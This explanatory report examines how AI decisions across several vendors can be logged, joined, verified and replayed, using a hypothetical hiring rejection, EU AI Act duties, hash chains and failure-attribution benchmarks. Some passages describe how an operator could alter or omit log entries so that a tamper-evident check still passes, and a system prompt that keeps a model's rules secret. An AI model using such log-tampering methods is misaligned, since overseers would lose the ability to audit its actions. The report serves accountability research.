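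Suppose Vendor A promises its clients that an employee approves every statement about a dismissal. Checking the log against that rule can give one of three results: "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". Nian and colleagues prove that if a field the rule requires is missing from every relevant entry, the result is "undecidable", however many events the log contains. They admit that this isn't a deep finding, but it implies that builders should write down the rules they expect to have to prove they followed, then check that the log has a field for each part of every rule.

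The method works only for rules that a machine can check from fields in the record. The rule "A profile must not contradict its source" can't be checked that way, so Vendor A could meet all five criteria and still send out the false line. A good log would let someone compare the profile with its source, but that person would still have to read both.

The paper gives no guidance on what score is good enough on each measure, leaving each organisation to decide. The team has not fully audited a working system against all five criteria. Its evidence that existing software falls short is indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, and the researchers argue that software this insecure is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The criteria are more convincing than the scan because anyone can apply them to a log and see what is missing.

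### What the AI Act requires

EU law will require some logging, but not soon and not in much detail. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help to identify risks and major modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. Article 12 doesn't mention challenges by the people affected. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, including the times of use and the people who verified a match. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Recruitment systems have no list of minimum contents, so Vendor A might well argue that its four-line log was enough.

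Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

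None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As with Article 86, systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Companies that want to prepare can use a guide to record-keeping from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA wrote it while the European technical standards were still pending.

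Six months is short for a chain of three companies, because Rosa may need up to nine months to get her data from all three in turn. Vendor A could lawfully have deleted its log by the time her letter arrived. A company that expects challenges should keep its logs at least until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed. Article 26(11) may help Rosa start sooner, because it requires a deployer to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

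The logging duties may also not cover the system where the error arose. Vendor B's scoring system evaluates candidates, so it is fairly clearly high-risk. Vendor A could argue that the duties don't apply to its system because it only prepares material for someone else's evaluation. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers whose tools or services it uses in that system, and Vendor B could use that agreement to insist on proper logs. But the agreement only has to cover what Vendor B needs for its own compliance.

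### Marks on AI-written text

Article 50(2) of the Act already requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones. If Vendor A's profile carried such a mark, Vendor B's system could at least treat the profile with more caution than a letter from a former employer.

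However, the profile probably doesn't need a mark. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* exempts output that passes only between machines, is processed automatically and is never exposed to humans. Rosa's profile fits this exemption if nobody at the employer can open it. There is also a narrow exemption for some output that businesses supply to each other. The rule is meant to stop people from mistaking AI-generated content for something else, and nobody designed it for a machine that treats another machine's output as true.

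Short texts also get lighter treatment. According to the law firm Freshfields, a voluntary code of practice on how companies can comply requires a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the wording) only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, so a brief profile could fall below the threshold. The code also calls for digitally signed and time-stamped metadata, but software can easily lose metadata when copying text between systems. Logging is optional under the code. PLMJ, another law firm, reports that the code describes logging as insufficient on its own but more suitable for text than fingerprinting, which is better for sound and images. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, points out that both methods need a registry database.

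Even a perfect mark would show only that AI wrote the profile. Nian and colleagues describe a more informative technique that hides a different signal in each AI agent's wording, so an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of the text to the right one. When the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, it identified the right agent only 22–24% of the time, although the alternatives did so at most 4% of the time. That might help an investigator who has only the text, but it is far too inaccurate to justify blaming a company for a sentence.

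### Keeping the first draft of a police report

California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, sets a stricter rule for police reports that officers write with AI. The police agency must keep the first AI-written draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the officer who used the AI and any video or audio used to produce the draft.

The law followed a dispute over Draft One, a product from the police equipment company Axon that turns body-camera audio into a draft report for the officer to edit. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not save the drafts. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. Without the first draft, no one can show whether the officer or the AI wrote a false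 sentence. Officers who type their own reports don't usually keep every draft either, but a defence lawyer can ask them why they wrote something false. An officer who overlooked a false sentence written by the AI can't explain from memory how it got there.

The same rule would suit Vendor A if its employees edit profiles before sending them. An auditor could compare the model's text with the edited version to see whether the model or an employee had introduced the dismissal. If Vendor A kept only the final text, an employee could blame the model.

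### What logging costs

Text takes up very little space. If the full record for one applicant came to 50 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 words, the records for a million applicants would take up 50 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Records of agents that take hundreds of steps would be larger, and audio and video far larger. Logging also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that their group's tool, which checks each action against a set of rules and writes a signed record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while language models typically take between one and thirty seconds to respond.

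The risk to privacy is a more serious drawback. A full log of Rosa's case contains a second copy of her employment history, the names of the people whose misconduct she reported, and the false statement, all of which somebody could steal or misuse. EU data protection law requires companies to collect and keep no more personal data than they need. *Auditable Agents* suggests redaction, restricted access and storing a *hash*, a short code computed from a text, in place of the text. But it doesn't establish which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit. A hash can later prove that a document is the one the system read, but nobody can recover the document from it. If Vendor A kept only hashes and deleted the source text, Rosa would lose her best evidence unless someone else had a copy.

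A log can also become evidence against the company that kept it, which worried Axon. Vendor B would benefit from a complete record, because it could show that the dismissal was already in the profile when the profile arrived, but Vendor A's record would prove that its own system had invented the dismissal. Vendor A therefore has the most important evidence and the least reason to keep it, unless a law or a customer's contract requires it to.

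Companies can reduce all these costs by logging selectively, but the usual ways of choosing which cases to log could make it harder for Rosa to contest her rejection. A random sample of 1% of cases works for estimating how often profiles contain errors, but has a 99% chance of leaving hers out. Logging only the cases where the model's confidence appeared low would miss a false statement generated with high confidence. An employer could keep full records only for people it rejected, which would preserve Rosa's record but make it harder to check whether the employer had treated successful applicants with similar histories the same way. Vendor A can't select records this way because nobody tells it who was rejected. It would have to keep every applicant's full record until the deadline for a challenge had passed, and could then delete the text.

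## Joining the records of several vendors

Suppose all three companies in Rosa's case kept thorough logs. A reviewer who collected them might still be unable to reconstruct the rejection, because each company designed its log for its own use. For example (the details are invented):

| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier for Rosa | Applicant 8812 | Candidate c-5f31 | Her email address |
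| Time of the handover | 09:14:15 | 10:11:16 | The date only |
| Format | One line of text per event | A structured record per score | A spreadsheet row |
| Retention period | 30 days | 180 days | One year |

Nothing in these records links applicant 8812 to candidate c-5f31. Vendor B's server is one time zone ahead and its clock runs three minutes slow, so the profile appears to have arrived before Vendor A sent it. The employer's software passed the profile from one vendor to the other without logging the handover. If that software also shortened the text to fit a form, the reviewer can't match the vendors' copies word for word either.

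Mismatched formats, time units and retention periods often make it hard for organisations to reconstruct a decision across several systems, according to Solozobov's *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026). *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example of the result. A traveller asks an AI agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, she can't tell which of the three agents was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

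### A joining procedure

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each participant record its own part and pass on enough context to link the records later. For Rosa's application, this could work as follows:

1. *Create a trace identifier.* When Rosa applies, the employer's system generates a long random number for her case.
2. *Pass it with every request.* W3C Trace Context, a web standard that engineers already use for finding faults, defines a header for this. The header contains the trace identifier and a shorter identifier for the step that sent the request. Every company logs both. The reviewer can then order the events by which step called which, so Vendor B's slow clock no longer matters.
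3. *Store a fingerprint of the content at both ends.* Vendor A computes a hash of the profile before sending it, and Vendor B computes one on arrival. If the two match, the text arrived unchanged. The companies must agree exactly which characters to include, because a single extra space produces a different hash.
4. *Exchange signed receipts.* Vendor A signs a statement containing the trace identifier, the time, and the hashes of the source text and the profile. Vendor B keeps this statement and returns a signed receipt for what it received. Only the signer holds the key that makes its signature, so neither company can easily deny the exchange later.
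5. *Let an authorised reviewer assemble the trail.* The reviewer requests every record with Rosa's trace identifier, works back from the rejection, checks the hashes and signatures, and lists what is missing.

Existing tools cover only part of this. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that W3C Trace Context would need extending to show who acted, on whose behalf and with what permission. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting traces, has conventions for labelling the details of AI calls, but its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development". Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, a company has to opt in to the event that holds a model's inputs and outputs, and can store it apart from the trace. A company could therefore follow the conventions and still have a trace that shows Vendor B called a model, but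 not the profile the model read.

The companies don't have to open their logs to one another. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests *signed pointers*, which give a record's location and number along with a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash of the text. An auditor can use these to check that the records link up before asking for anything confidential.

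### What a hash chain can prove

A vendor could still edit its own log before the reviewer arrives. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next one. In the software that Ojewale and colleagues built, the hash of entry *i* is

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*e*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where *e*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses the word "GENESIS" instead. SHA-256 is a standard way of computing hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

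Suppose that, after Rosa complains, an employee at Vendor A changes the stored profile from "dismissed for misconduct" to "reported misconduct". The reviewer recalculates the chain from the beginning (the codes are invented and shortened):

| Entry | Stored hash | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents retrieved | a41c | a41c |
| 2. Profile written | 7be0 | 19d3 |
| 3. Profile sent | c852 | 05fa |

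The check fails at entry 2, and every later hash is wrong too. But a more careful employee would also replace the stored hashes with the recalculated ones, and the altered log would then pass. To catch this, somebody outside Vendor A needs a copy of a hash from before the change. If Vendor A's signed statement to Vendor B included c852, the altered chain, which now ends in 05fa, would not match it. An independent register could hold the copy instead. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes keeping evidence records in independent custody because an operator can alter any log it controls.

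A hash chain can't reveal an entry that nobody wrote. Suppose Vendor A's model ran twice and the software logged only one run. The chain still verifies, just as it would if the model had run once. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this in general by comparing pairs of histories like these. If a claim such as "we logged every run" is true in one history and false in the other, and both leave the same records, then no reliable rule that uses only those records can confirm or refute the claim. Signatures don't help, because they cover only the entries that exist.

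The remedy for a log that may be incomplete is a second record kept by another party. In Zhao's invented example, an AI agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, while the company's mail gateway shows four. Comparing the two records reveals the discrepancy but not its cause, since a person might have sent the fourth email from the same account.

*Hearsay* (2026) tested how much this matters in practice. The researchers ran fourteen tasks on five harnesses (a harness is the software that runs an AI agent), then asked AI models from three vendors and a panel of people to examine the records. Examiners could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but even the best noticed only half of the changes the researchers had made to the records. Zhao cites a further result from this research, in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted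 omissions and fabrications, while a log outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the proof predicts the result for omissions. In all sixteen agent frameworks the researchers checked, only the harness wrote to the log.

In Rosa's case, the signed receipts mean that both sides record the handover, so they would reveal a profile that Vendor A sent but didn't log, though not an unlogged model run inside Vendor A. If the employer supplied the source documents, its log could at least confirm which documents Vendor A received.

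### Rosa complains on day 45

Vendor A deletes its logs after 30 days and Vendor B after 180. Rosa complains on day 45, by which time Vendor A has nothing left. What a reviewer can still prove depends on whether the vendors exchanged signed statements:

| Question | Separate logs only | With signed statements |
|---|---|---|
| Did the profile contain the false line? | Yes, from Vendor B's copy | Yes |
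| Did it come from Vendor A? | Vendor B says so | Yes |
| What did the source text say? | Unknown | Unknown, unless someone has a copy that matches the hash |
| Did Vendor A's model or an employee add the line? | Unknown | Unknown |

Rosa most needs the source text. If her former employer still has the document, a reviewer can hash it and compare the result with the hash in Vendor A's statement. A match would prove that Vendor A used a document recording that Rosa reported misconduct, then sent out a profile with the opposite information.

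Without a copy, the verdict would again be "undecidable", and Zhao would have the auditor name the missing record and report its loss as a separate failing. This is fair to Vendor A, which may only have followed its deletion schedule, but it leaves Rosa's complaint unproven. Zhao does not say who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. A contract could settle this in advance, for example by presuming that a profile was wrong if the vendor deleted the evidence before an agreed date.

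Several other contract terms would have helped, though not equally:

- *Equal retention.* Vendor A keeps its records for as long as Vendor B does. This is the simplest solution, and the AI Act's six-month minimum would have had a similar effect if it had applied.
- *A freeze on deletion.* Whichever company receives a complaint passes the trace identifier to the others, and they stop deleting. This does nothing for Rosa, whose complaint came 15 days too late.
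- *Notice of rejections.* The employer reports each rejection to both vendors on the day, and they keep those records for longer. Vendor A then no longer has to keep every applicant's records for that long. The drawback is that it learns of Rosa's rejection.
- *A copy elsewhere.* Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an arrangement in which each AI agent sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. Vendor B would then have had Vendor A's records until day 180, but it would also have held a sensitive document that it didn't need for scoring.

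The employer would have to put these terms in both contracts, because the vendors may have no contract with each other. Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors which party writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. A small employer may have little power to insist on these terms.

A legal rule would not depend on bargaining power. Regulations for vehicle software already require end-to-end traceability, as *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) points out, but AI agents in power systems, robotics and communication networks face no equivalent. The paper predicts that the first requirement spanning several sectors will come only after an incident forces it.

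### Closed models and hidden instructions

Even generous contracts between these three companies may not cover everyone involved. Vendor A probably sends requests to a large AI company's commercial language model rather than running its own. Solozobov points out that a customer can't compel such a provider to reveal the model's reasoning, the constraints it checked or how well calibrated its confidence is. The proposed solutions are standards for what these services should record, or wrapper software that captures whatever a customer can observe from outside.

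In Rosa's case, the wrapper would supply most of the useful records. Vendor A can log the text it sent to the model and the text that came back, and comparing the two would show that the error arose in between. It can't log why the error arose, or whether the AI company had changed anything on its side that morning. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't solve a harder case, in which a service refuses to record what happened at its own boundary.

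Vendor A may be unable to see the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that takes precedence over the user's request. The AI company writes one, and each company that builds on the model can add its own instructions. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that these companies generally see only their own additions, so perhaps nobody knows all the instructions behind an output. Asking the model does not solve this, because the prompt can tell it not to answer. Microsoft, for example, has suggested a prompt for its Azure OpenAI Service that tells the model to decline to reveal its rules.

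System prompts can affect decisions about people. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models the same information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. Putting the information there could also shift the models' rankings of groups for resource allocation further from the baseline. A reviewer who has only the user's message therefore lacks part of what shaped the output. The experiment tested demographic bias rather than factual errors, so it doesn't show that a hidden instruction would turn "reported" into "dismissed for". Neumann and colleagues want audits to include system prompts. Companies could allow this without publishing their prompts by logging a hash of the current prompt under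 the trace identifier and giving reviewers the full text on request.

Chains of AI agents create a further difficulty because each agent keeps its own temporary context and often discards it when the task ends. Solozobov rated four types of system by how many of six kinds of evidence each produces without extra equipment. Fixed-rule systems produced five, combinations of rules and machine learning three, conventional machine learning with human review one, and multi-agent systems none. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, not measurements, but the pattern fits Rosa's case, where the step that needs the least explanation is the employer's cut-off, a fixed rule that anyone can reconstruct from the score.

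### Who keeps the trail together

Somebody has to create the trace identifier and make sure that every company uses it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. The report's principle of auditability requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. When several agents work together, the report makes whoever runs the *orchestration layer*, the software that hands out tasks and passes on the results, responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent.

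In Rosa's case the orchestrator is the employer, whose software calls Vendor A and then Vendor B. If the employer had bought a single product from Vendor B, which itself called Vendor A, the orchestrator would be Vendor B. It makes sense to give the orchestrator the duty, because it is the one party that knows every participant and can refuse to work with a vendor that keeps poor records. However, Rosa may be complaining about the orchestrator itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an auditing service that is independent of the companies whose actions it records.

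The principle doesn't work in an open chain, which has no orchestrator. Suppose Vendor A's system had found the false claim on a website, in a post that an AI agent had written weeks earlier. Vendor A could send a trace identifier when it fetched the page, but the agent had none when it wrote the post, and nobody could have told it to keep records. The agent's operator might since have deleted everything, as the operator of MJ Rathbun did.

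A workable substitute would be to give the duty to whoever brings outside text into a pipeline. Vendor A would save the page as it stood, with its address, the time and a hash, and begin the trail there. Rosa could then see where the false claim came from and contact the website. The trail wouldn't show who or what wrote the claim, or what the author had relied on.

### Standards in progress

Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which every consequential action by an agent can be traced to a person, stays within what that person authorised, and can still be challenged. Several standards bodies are working on parts of the problem, but as of September 2026 none had finished a standard that would join Rosa's records.

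The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two relevant drafts in summer 2026. According to Zhao, AI 300-1 covers documentation for datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, while AI 200-2 is about evaluation. Neither draft specifies what Vendor A should record when it hands over a profile.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has gone further on identity. Its draft AI Identity Management System (AIMS) became a working-group document in September. An early version, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), required every agent to have a unique identifier, which had to stay stable for audit records to make sense. AIMS is mainly meant to combine existing standards. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of the draft's origins, describes the problem as an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards.

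AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao points out that the minimum fields include the action and omit details such as an email's recipient. A record that met the minimum might show that Vendor B's agent scored a candidate without showing which profile it used. Knowing which agent acted helps to check signatures, but it doesn't identify the text that passed between agents.

Work on the trail itself is at an earlier stage. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May to consider a working group on auditing across organisations. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is an individual submission with no official standing, and it expires in March 2027 unless renewed. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a common log format, which would help with the mismatched records at the start of Rosa's case, but that draft was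 due to expire in September.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is closest to finishing a standard. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, while a European standard, prEN 18229-1, was less advanced. Both are meant to support the AI Act's logging duty. By late September the European standard was awaiting approval.

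### Who may see the joined trail

A joined trail reveals more than the separate logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared identifier lets companies follow one person's activity across services, and exposes how many parties took part and who they were. They suggest encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or using a different identifier for each pair of companies. Publishing only hashes in a public register leaves some risk, since an entry shows that something happened at a certain time.

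Rosa needs only the parts of the trail that show the statements about her, the passages they came from, and the name of the company responsible for each step. None of the laws described so far gives her the whole joined trail. In the EU, the closest she can get is to piece together the companies' replies to her access requests, without any trade secrets that a court or data protection authority lets them withhold.

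A court hearing her claim would need more, including the prompts, the signatures and the original records, but only for her case. A regulator has reason to examine other cases too. If Vendor A's system reversed the meaning of one document, it may have done the same with documents from applicants who never complained, and only someone with access to many trails could find those cases.

An independent auditor could be the most practical choice for an ordinary complaint. The auditor could read confidential material from all three companies and give Rosa a short finding, such as "the profile contradicts its source", without revealing the prompts or the names of the people she had reported. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging each time someone inspects exported records, so that Rosa or a court could later check who had seen them. But if the employer chooses and pays the auditor, Rosa has some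 reason to doubt the finding.

The reviewer has to be able to find Rosa's case. Vendor A lists her as applicant 8812, a number she has never seen. If the employer printed a case reference in its rejection message and kept a private list matching that reference to the trace identifier, Rosa could quote the reference in her first letter, and every company would know which records to keep.

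## Working out which system's output caused the decision

With Rosa's joined trail, a reviewer can see that the profile contained the false line and that Vendor B's system read the profile. The reviewer can't tell from this whether Rosa lost the job because of that line, which was one of perhaps forty statements in the profile. The reviewer has to find out both where the error entered the chain and whether the outcome would have been different without it, and a method for finding out one may not help with the other.

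### Combining the vendors' explanations

The easiest method requires no access to anyone's system. Vendor A explains how the source text affected the profile, Vendor B explains how the profile affected the score, and the employer combines the two explanations. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studied how accurate the combined explanation would be, using the example of a hiring tool that relies on other companies' services.

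*Local linear explanations* include the popular methods LIME and SHAP. The provider makes many small random changes to one person's data and records how each one affects the output. It then fits the straight-line formula that best predicts those effects. The formula's weights, such as "one more year of experience adds 2 points", hold only for people very similar to this one.

For small enough changes these weights are derivatives, so the chain rule from calculus combines them:

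weights for the whole chain = downstream weights × upstream weights

If several systems feed into another, the employer multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. Suppose Vendor A's system produced a reliability rating instead of a written profile. If one disciplinary record lowers the rating by 2 points, and each rating point is worth 3 points of Vendor B's score, the record lowers the applicant's score by 6 points. But both vendors can only estimate their weights. If each estimate is 10% too high, at 2.2 and 3.3, the employer will report a reduction of 7.26 points, which is 21% too high.

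Hopkins and colleagues prove a limit on how far such errors can grow. Take a straight chain of *d* systems. Write *u* for the expected squared error in the explanation of the system furthest upstream, and *v* for the error in the combined explanation at the end. Then

*v* ≤ *g*ᵈ⁻¹*u* + *a*(1 + *g* + … + *g*ᵈ⁻²)

where *g* is a growth constant and *a* is an added constant. The first part is the original error, which grows by a factor of *g* at every later system. The second part is the new error that each later system adds, which then grows in the same way. With illustrative values of *u* = 0.01, *g* = 2, *a* = 0.01 and *d* = 4, the first part is 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 and the second is 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 0.07. The bound is therefore 0.15, or fifteen times the original error. For two systems it would be 0.03, and for eight it would be 2.55.

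The error could be smaller than this bound, although the paper also shows that the bound is tight. The growth is exponential only if *g* is greater than 1. Since *g* depends on how strongly each system reacts to its inputs and how noisy the explanations are, the error might stay small if the systems react weakly and the explanations have little noise. The proof also assumes that each company's errors average zero and don't depend on anything upstream. Two vendors that both play down the effect of disciplinary records would break that assumption.

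The researchers then simulated chains of small neural networks trained on synthetic data, running 50 trials of 100 cases each. For every case they compared two explanations, one that combined the separate companies' explanations and one produced by querying the whole chain directly. The two agreed less on which way a person should change to flip the outcome when the chain was longer and when each system had more suppliers. People who followed the combined explanation also had to change more before it flipped.

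None of this measures what happens in a chain of language models. The researchers point out that they could have used untrained networks, because they were studying the explanations and not the quality of the predictions. Their method also depends on small changes to numbers, but Vendor A's system writes sentences, and "reported misconduct" can't be changed gradually into "dismissed for misconduct". Some information is probably lost between vendors of language models too, but the theorem can't be used to calculate how much.

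Even perfect explanations would not reveal the misreading. A combined explanation that a passage about misconduct lowered Rosa's score by 7 points would be just as true if Vendor A's system had read the passage correctly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) draws the same distinction between knowing where information came from and knowing where it went wrong.

A downstream company could avoid the growing error by querying the upstream systems itself, but Hopkins and colleagues note that LIME typically takes hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation. Anyone with that much access can test the suspect sentence directly in far fewer runs.

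### Replay with one input changed

To replay Rosa's case, a reviewer needs the exact profile, Vendor B's system in the same version, and its prompt and settings. She runs the profile as it was, then runs it without the false sentence and with everything else the same. Suppose Vendor B's system is a language model whose scores vary, so she runs each version 20 times (the figures are invented):

| Profile | Runs in which Rosa reaches 60 |
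|---|---|
| With the false sentence | 1 of 20 |
| Without it | 17 of 20 |

She needs repeated runs because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an AI agent can take a different route each time it does the same task. If the true pass rates are 5% with the sentence and 85% without it, a single run of each version has about a 19% chance of not showing Rosa failing with the sentence and passing without it. With 20 runs of each version, if the sentence made no difference and the 18 passes had fallen at random among the 40 runs, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in five million tries. The pass rates themselves are less certain. Their 95% confidence intervals are roughly 1–24% with the sentence and 64–95% without it.

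Rosa fails 19 times out of 20 with the sentence and 3 times out of 20 without it. If the sentence never helps her, it accounts for about 16 of the 19 failures, so there is roughly an 84% chance that the original rejection would not have happened without it.

Correcting the sentence is a slightly different test from removing it. If the reviewer replaces "dismissed for misconduct" with "reported misconduct", she learns what would have happened if Vendor A's system had read the document properly. If Rosa then passes only 8 times out of 20, Vendor B's system seems to penalise people who report misconduct, which is a separate problem that Vendor A didn't cause.

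The reviewer should also reword a harmless sentence, in case any edit at all shifts the scores. In an experiment on AI judges, Xu and Gao (2026, *Auditing Failure Attribution*) reworded the faulty step in a log and then, as a similar control, the step before it. Since Vendor B may be the only company able to run the test, the reviewer should fix the number of runs in advance and ask for every result. Otherwise Vendor B could repeat the test until it got results it liked.

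She can also rerun Vendor A's system on the same source text. Suppose the false dismissal turns up in 6 of 20 new profiles, but in none of 20 after she deletes an instruction to list any disciplinary problems. Chance alone would produce a split like that only about 1% of the time, so the instruction is probably part of the cause. If the false dismissal appeared in none of 200 new profiles, the model would probably make this mistake less than 1.5% of the time, and she should ask whether an employee added the false dismissal.

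### When the model has changed

If Vendor B has replaced its model since the rejection, a replay tests the new one. Suppose Rosa now passes 15 times out of 20 with the false sentence and 18 times without it. The new model usually passes the same profile that the old one rejected, so this small difference is poor evidence that the sentence hardly mattered to the old model. The reviewer should first check that the unchanged profile still fails. Even if it does, the new model might be rejecting Rosa for a different reason, so the result would be weaker evidence than a replay on the original model.

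If Vendor B rents its model from a large AI company and that company retires the model, Vendor B may be unable to repeat the decision, even if it kept all its own code, prompts and logs. A contract could require the AI company to keep old versions available until the deadline for complaints, but a small vendor would probably struggle to get that term.

Even with a perfect replay, the reviewer still needs the source text to show that the sentence is false. Solozobov makes the related point that many logs hold enough data to replay a decision but too little to judge whether it was appropriate.

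### When either of two sentences would have been enough

Suppose the profile contained a second false sentence, that Rosa had walked out of another job without notice. The reviewer tests all four combinations (again with invented figures):

| Dismissal | Leaving without notice | Runs in which Rosa reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|
| In | In | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | In | 1 of 20 |
| In | Removed | 1 of 20 |
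| Removed | Removed | 17 of 20 |

If she had removed only one sentence at a time, she would have concluded that neither mattered. If different vendors had written them, each could truthfully say that deleting its sentence changed almost nothing. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, which means that each cause is enough by itself, so neither is necessary.

The reviewer can solve this by also working in the other direction. They remove every statement that Rosa disputes, confirm that she now usually passes, and then restore each statement on its own. Here, restoring either statement takes her from 17 passes to 1, which shows that either is enough to make her usually fail. With ten disputed statements, this takes twelve versions of the profile, including the original and the one with all ten removed. Testing every combination of forty statements would take about a trillion versions.

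This shortcut relies on Rosa having seen the whole profile. It also misses statements that count against her only in combination, such as a gap in her work history that matters only alongside a dismissal. The reviewer could look for these by testing pairs. Forty statements make 780 pairs, or 15,600 runs at 20 runs each, which is a lot for one complaint but not impossible.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, can divide the blame between the two sentences. It averages the effect of removing each sentence over every order in which the reviewer could remove them. Removing the dismissal first gains Rosa 1 pass, and removing it second gains her 16, for an average of 8.5. The other sentence has the same average, so each is assigned half of the 17 passes. This split is a convention that may be reasonable for sharing a bill, but it doesn't show what happened inside Vendor B's system.

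If the second sentence is true, however, correcting the dismissal would leave Rosa with 1 pass in 20. Vendor B could fairly say that she would almost certainly have failed anyway, although Vendor A would still have written something false about her.

### Automated attribution from logs

A reviewer can replay a case only if she suspects a particular output. Rosa can point to one as soon as she sees the profile, but a team of AI agents may take hundreds of steps without anyone knowing which one to doubt. Researchers have therefore tried giving a language model the log of a failed run and asking it which agent caused the failure and at which step.

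The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes it as 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, with labels agreed by human experts. Each label marks the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones free to adjust. To find it, the experts in effect replay the run in their heads with the mistake corrected.

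The decisive mistake can come long before anyone would notice it. In an example from *Fine-MFA* (2026), an agent filling in a reimbursement form misreads a grade B as an A at step 26. It applies the wrong allowance at step 75, and the inflated figure enters the form at step 83. An investigator who looked only at the last few steps would see the agent correctly applying the rule for grade A.

Benchmarks score identifying the responsible agent separately from identifying the responsible step. Identifying the agent is easier, because one agent may act many times and choosing any of its steps gives the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). *AgenTracer*, an early attempt to train a model specifically to attribute failures, reported that the reasoning models then available were generally less than 10% accurate.

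Results have improved a good deal since then. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods under the same conditions as their own. CoLFA starts from the final result and works back through the handoffs between agents, so the model reads the relevant steps in detail and only an outline of the rest. Its best scores on Who&When were 70% for identifying the agent and 47% for identifying the step. One of the same models scored 60% and 17% when given the whole log. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* had earlier reported about 77% for the agent and between 29% and 52% for the step, but when Luo and colleagues reran that method with other models, it scored about 60% and 30%.

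On Who&When, Luo and colleagues also told the model the correct final answer. They didn't do so on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 longer logs that average 156 steps. CoLFA found the exact step 24% of the time on LongRCA, and its guesses were on average about 35 steps off. A more capable model doesn't seem to be an easy fix, since CoLFA's step accuracy on Who&When was 46% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, about the same as with the much lighter GLM-5.3-Flash.

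Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested how much the contents of the log matter. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures, each with complete records and software for rerunning it. With full records, an AI investigator found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it found the step 17% of the time. Letting it rerun cases to check its guesses raised the figure only from 30% to 33%, perhaps because a rerun can rule out a wrong guess but doesn't suggest the right one.

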